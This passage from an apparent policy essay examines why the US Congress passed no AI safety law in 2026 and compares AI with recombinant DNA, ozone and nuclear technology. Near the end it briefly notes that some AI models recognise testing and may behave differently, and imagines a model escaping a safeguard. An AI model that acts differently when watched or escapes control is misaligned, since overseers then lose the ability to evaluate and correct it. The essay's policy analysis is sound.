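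A Democratic Congress can hold committee hearings, demand documents from AI companies and refuse to preempt state laws, all without the president's signature. Refusing preemption gives it leverage, because Trump and Cruz want one national standard and cannot get it from Congress without Democratic votes. A deal that trades preemption for federal safety duties, like the one in the House draft of June, may therefore be the most likely route to a law.

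### The appeals of 30 November

On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made new appeals within hours of one another. In the second part of his essay, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block a model's training as well as its release. Anthropic's June framework had applied its penalties only to deployment, so his position had become stricter in less than six months.

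Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit. Like other if-then rules, this one is weak because nobody can reliably measure when a model reaches the limit. They also warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

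Hassabis endorsed a proposal from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Few governments would object to that principle, but a pact would need to define control and let someone verify it. Britain's own record is mixed. In June, the House of Commons passed a cybersecurity bill, but without the AI shutdown powers some MPs had proposed.

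American support for a pact also looks unlikely for now. In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A few days later, Trump played down even this modest step, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

By 2 December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, the appeals had produced "no new laws", according to VandeHei and Allen. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the proposals that House members made in November had become law.

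### What did the votes on data centres show?

Voters who could decide directly were much more willing to restrict AI's growth. On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Part of the difference is the number of steps. A federal bill usually has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president. If it had a 60% chance at each step (an invented figure) and the steps were independent, it would become law about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). A ballot measure has to win only one vote, so with the same odds it would pass 60% of the time.

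The results probably reflect concern about local effects far more than fear of catastrophe. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Capital B (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Trump seemed to share this view. At the September meeting, he said the executives had agreed to win communities over with more money for local schools or steps to reduce energy costs. Neither measure would address fears that AI might escape human control.

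However, we cannot tell from a vote against a data centre why someone opposed it, and some people may have had several reasons. Heavy news coverage of dangerous AI could have made residents less willing to tolerate noise or higher bills for the industry's sake. Researchers could test this by comparing these votes with votes on projects unrelated to AI, such as factories, that are as large and use as much water. They could also check whether opposition disappears when a developer covers the local costs.

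The places that voted were also not typical of the country. Campaigners are most likely to organise a ballot measure where a project has already angered people, so the results do not show how the average American would vote.

A local ban would do little to prevent extinction, even if every opponent had that risk in mind. The developer can build in the next county, and Trump suggested that companies facing continued opposition would go overseas. Widespread bans could slow the industry by making computing power scarcer, but they would not require anyone to test a model or report an incident. The votes show that strong public feeling can bind AI companies when people see a concrete harm and have a direct way to block it, but they are weak evidence that voters want rules against catastrophe.

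### Which links in the chain held?

The seven steps by which awareness is supposed to reduce risk fared very differently in 2026:

| Step | Result by early December |
|---|---|
| People learn of the danger | Held: unprompted awareness rose to about a third |
| They worry | Mostly held, but many were already worried |
| They rank AI high among issues | Partly held: AI rose quickly but stayed far behind the cost of living |
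| They vote or campaign on it | Unclear in the congressional elections |
| Politicians respond | Held: members of both parties proposed bills |
| The legislature passes a law | Failed in Congress |
| An agency enforces it and companies change | No new federal law to enforce |

But many politicians seem to have reacted to the attack on Hugging Face and to the executives, not to voters, so the early steps did not happen in the expected order. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Public concern may have made politicians more willing to listen, but Congress might have produced many of the same bills without an awareness campaign.

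Companies also changed some of their conduct without a law requiring it. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns, and Altman said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. Anthropic later delayed its next training run. No law obliges either company to do the same next time. It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to public alarm, because fear of lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity could also have contributed.

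### Why did Congress not act?

Lack of time is the simplest explanation. When Amodei published his essay, the election was just over seven weeks away and Congress was about to leave Washington to campaign. Four days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for acting before the midterms "essentially shut". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

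But Congress can act quickly when its leaders want to. It approved a $700 billion bank rescue about a month before the 2008 election. Warner had also announced his testing bill in July, so AI safety was not a new subject in September. Congress has been slow to regulate technology even without a deadline. A bipartisan bill to protect children online has stalled repeatedly, although parents understand the danger well.

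Low salience helps explain why leaders felt able to wait. Many voters wanted regulation, but few would punish a politician for delaying it. Cruz, for example, had won another six-year term in 2024, so he did not face voters in November. Warner did, and made AI central to his campaign. But low salience is only part of the explanation, because Congress often passes bills that hardly any voters have heard of, and can do so easily if nobody powerful objects. That autumn, the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on healthcare cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency.

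Trump's most consistent reason was rivalry with China. That is a serious argument against a slowdown that China does not join, but a much weaker one against incident reports or safety plans, which would slow American companies very little. Even a 45-day review before release would not necessarily delay training. Cruz also framed AI as a race with China, but he was still negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk, so he evidently thought some rules were compatible with winning.

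Trump and Sacks used distrust of the companies as a reason to ignore the executives' warnings. Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, used it to argue for mandatory rules. He asked whether companies about to go public would put safety ahead of their share price. Suspicion of Amodei is a poor reason to reject the bill, which Schatz and Warner wrote partly because they also distrusted the companies.

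Party control, especially the president's opposition, is the most convincing explanation. Republicans ran both chambers, and Johnson largely deferred to the White House. After the September meeting, he praised the companies' voluntary standards and did not commit to any legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. Republican senators such as Hawley and Kennedy wanted new rules but could not force a vote.

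Party differences do not fully explain the delay, because Democrats had no agreed plan either. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally favoured stricter rules than Republicans, but that both parties were divided internally. Some of the delay might have happened under any president.

The next Congress will help show which of these explanations is right. If Republican control of the House and Senate was the main obstacle, a safety bill should reach Trump's desk in 2027. If he vetoes it, his opposition will have mattered more than the lack of time. If Democrats hold both chambers for a year and never bring a bill to a vote, low salience or their own disagreements will seem a more likely explanation than they do now.

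## Have warnings and early rules worked for other technologies?

Congress passed no AI safety law in 2026, but a year without a law is not unusual by the standards of earlier technologies. Governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty to protect the ozone layer after scientists first warned about it. Writers on AI policy often cite that treaty, along with the early rules on genetic engineering, the campaign against nuclear weapons and the regulation of nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics often object that the technologies are too different, but Hatz finds the comparison useful, partly as a warning about approaches that failed.

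### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA, and insert it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another scientist objected in 1971, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA from bacteria or other viruses. The scientists stopped, although nobody was known to have been harmed. Fredrickson (1991) recounts this history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the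 main American funder of medical research, for much of the controversy.

A 2023 letter similarly called for a pause in AI training, but the AI laboratories ignored it. Berg's committee probably succeeded because its members were asking their own small profession to wait, and few of their colleagues had customers or investors to satisfy.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the work. They sorted experiments by how dangerous each seemed and matched them to precautions, which included physical ones, such as secure laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that courts could hold them liable for accidents and that the government might regulate them. The organisers wrote a statement overnight,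 and the participants approved it the next day with only four or five votes against. One dissenter was James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and to start the pause.

An NIH committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the NIH published full guidelines in July 1976. Scientists had a strong reason to comply because the NIH could withdraw their funding. In 1980, when Martin Cline of UCLA tried the technique on two patients without permission, the NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his access to new ones for three years.

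The rules loosened as evidence accumulated. By 1977, researchers had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the new version suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. By about 1982, local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

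LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set research back by two or three years at most. He considers that delay reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. He thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they lacked a clear procedure for revision. Fredrickson points out that the restrictions also made it harder to do the experiments that would have revealed the true risks.

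The scientists wanted to regulate themselves quietly, but their warning alarmed the public, several towns held angry debates about local laboratories, and members of Congress drafted bills to control the research. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his time on the issue from 1976 to 1978. People now cite Asilomar in support of so many positions that one speaker quoted by Michigan Public (2025) called it a "mythical sort of event".

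### The ozone layer

By the 1970s, companies were using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break up and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

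American consumers reacted faster than the federal government. In 1975, the household products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. According to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), CFC emissions from aerosols fell 41% before the ban on most such sprays took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The change was fairly easy because other gases, or a simple pump, could do the same job.

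Progress then stalled. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls in 1980, but producers organised against them, and reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont, a chemical company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, stopped funding its research on substitutes. The reassuring forecasts were wrong, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) describes the threat as far worse than scientists had forecast.

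The ozone hole focused attention on ozone depletion, although researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. In 1986, DuPont supported limits on world CFC production. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had a commercial motive as well as a scientific one. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would pay that price only if governments restricted the cheaper chemicals.

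The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. Later amendments were much stricter, and the United States and the European Union had ended almost all production by 1996. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* reports that world consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell by almost 99% between 1986 and 2021. Production must have fallen by about as much, because consumption is roughly production plus imports minus exports, and imports and exports cancel out worldwide.

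The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, it is projected to return to 1980 levels in 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

The Montreal Protocol was unusually easy to enforce. Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, explains that few companies made CFCs and that governments limited production because it was easier to monitor than emissions. In the United States, a system of tradable permits needed only four EPA staff. Some producers still cheated, but scientists could detect the gas in the air even if no one had reported it. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that scientists found unexpected emissions of one banned CFC between 2012 and 2017, with about 60% of the increase coming from eastern China.

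It is less clear how much public opinion contributed. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke notes that Americans ranked ozone depletion only 14th out of 28 environmental problems in a poll from the winter of 1987–88. But the poll came about three months after the treaty, and some people may have stopped worrying because they thought governments had dealt with the problem, as the thermostat model would predict. Pielke also notes that newspapers paid little attention to the issue between 1977 and 1985, which is better evidence for his view.

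Public concern about CFCs probably mattered most in the 1970s, through what people bought rather than how they voted. Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, which left DuPont and its domestic competitors with too many factories and low profits. That made switching to expensive substitutes more attractive a decade later.

### Nuclear weapons

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, drew about 100 million viewers on 20 November 1983, according to *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), more than most awareness campaigns ever reach. Disarmament campaigners hoped the film would win people over to their cause, while supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would cause panic.

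In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*. They found that the film did not transform people's views on nuclear war or weapons, or start a new protest movement. The one surprising change was a boost for President Reagan, whose arms build-up the campaigners opposed. Overpeck adds that telephone hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

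Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found larger effects in *Fallout From The Day After* because they asked about feelings and intentions as well as policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities but less confident that their own actions could help prevent a war. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, so the publicity must have contributed, and the film's own effect is hard to isolate.

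These results are a warning for AI campaigners. The film made viewers more worried, but most already agreed with the main demand of campaigners at the time, so there were few people left to persuade. It also made viewers feel less able to help, which may be why so few of those who intended to act went on to form a lasting movement.

The most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw the film before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the film and other events that autumn led him to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy. But Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe.

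In the early 1980s, the main antinuclear movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" had much broader support than most protest causes. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72%.

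The nuclear freeze movement did not win a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election easily the next year, and the movement then dwindled. A large majority can support a policy and still vote for a president who rejects it, a difficulty freeze supporters shared with people who want AI regulation today.

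Historians disagree about whether the movement succeeded indirectly. Wittner points out that Reagan began saying "a nuclear war cannot be won" in April 1982, shortly after senators announced a freeze resolution. He also argues that Western activists influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who later agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. But in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, Peterson (2011) says Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because the arms build-up continued and the movement failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term.

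Reagan's own beliefs complicate both accounts. Peterson notes that in 1945 Reagan belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons. Leffler considers Reagan's desire for abolition more important than his arms build-up, and Gorbachev more important than either. The freeze movement clearly changed what Reagan said in public and probably made arms talks more attractive to him, but the evidence that it caused the treaties is much weaker.

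### Did fear of nuclear power do more harm than good?

Nuclear power is the standard example of public fear leading to harmful rules. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear plant. Large protests followed, and regulators demanded expensive safety improvements. Critics blame such rules for a switch to fossil fuels, whose air pollution has killed many people.

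The strength of this argument depends on how much of the switch from nuclear power to coal the rules caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety rules prevent 10 deaths a year from reactor accidents, but power companies build coal plants instead of reactors and the pollution kills 200 people a year. If the rules caused the whole switch, they caused 190 more deaths a year than they prevented. If they caused only a twentieth of it, they caused 10 deaths a year, the same number they prevented.

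Defenders of the rules can point to other causes. American power companies were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and high interest rates made long projects expensive. Strict rules may also partly explain reactors' good safety record. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster showed how dangerous a badly designed reactor could be under weak oversight.

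Coal probably did kill far more people than nuclear accidents, as the critics say, but much of that harm came from weak rules on coal. A government that had regulated both equally strictly would have had less reason to choose coal. Anyone proposing a strict rule for AI should ask what people would use instead and whether it would be safer.

Genetically modified crops, which scientists developed from recombinant DNA techniques, have caused a similar dispute. The European Union approved almost no new ones between 1998 and 2004, although major scientific reviews have found no good evidence that approved crops are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Supporters of caution reply that the early crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, so European shoppers gave up little. This reply is weaker for poor countries, where better harvests matter more.

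### How does advanced AI compare?

Five conditions help explain how easy these technologies were to control. In the table below, "yes" is worth two points, "partly" one and "no" none. The scores are rough judgments, and the conditions may not be equally important.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
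| Few producers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Good substitutes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Easy verification | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Industry gains from rules | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Total out of 10 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

AI has caused visible harm, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but no catastrophe. Few developers lead the field now, though more will join them as costs fall. Copied models are much harder to find than large data centres.

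The lack of a substitute is a bigger obstacle. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but nothing else offers what companies hope to get from a system that outperforms people at most tasks, though narrower AI tools could provide some of the benefits. Some AI executives want limits, but unlike DuPont, none of them has a safer and more profitable product that would sell only if governments banned the current one.

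A technology with a low score can still be controlled. Recombinant DNA has the lowest total, yet scientists followed the rules, largely because one agency controlled so much of their funding. No government has that kind of control over AI companies, which raise most of their money from private investors. A rule can also be unwise despite a high score, as the dispute over nuclear power shows.

AI also differs from all four technologies in two ways not shown in the table. First, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Second, developers use their models to build better ones, so the danger can grow quickly while regulators are still studying it. If a treaty on AI took 13 years, as the ozone treaty did, it would apply to systems very different from those that prompted the first warnings.

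### Why successes can mislead

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the ozone treaty because it worked and Asilomar because it was dramatic. They are less likely to cite a warning that governments ignored, or a rule against a danger that never existed. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, for example, but companies sold it for most of the century.

The absence of a disaster also doesn't prove that a rule prevented one. Suppose that 100 new technologies prompt early warnings, but only 10 are dangerous. Governments regulate 50, including five of the dangerous ones, and the rules prevent four of the five disasters. Of the 50 regulated technologies, 49 then cause no disaster, but the rules made the difference for only four of those, or about 8%, so crediting the rule in any single case would probably be wrong.

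The rules still work very well in this example, because the 50 unregulated technologies cause five disasters and the regulated ones cause only one. But researchers can see this only by comparing the two groups, and they can't compare our world with one in which nobody held the Asilomar conference. Fredrickson therefore argues that it is unfair to judge the conference by whether the feared accidents happened. He also wouldn't judge it by the enormous benefits that the research later produced, because nobody in 1975 could have known about either outcome.

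Ozone is a partial exception because scientists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* estimates that, without the treaty, the tropics would have had about 5% less ozone by around 2010, with larger losses near the poles. The simulation assumes that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year after 1987. It may overstate the treaty's effect, since consumers or individual governments might have reduced CFC use anyway.

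Nobody can yet simulate a world without AI regulation in this way. Records of near misses would be the closest substitute. If a legally required safeguard stopped a model from escaping, investigators could examine what the model had been doing and estimate how much damage it would have caused.
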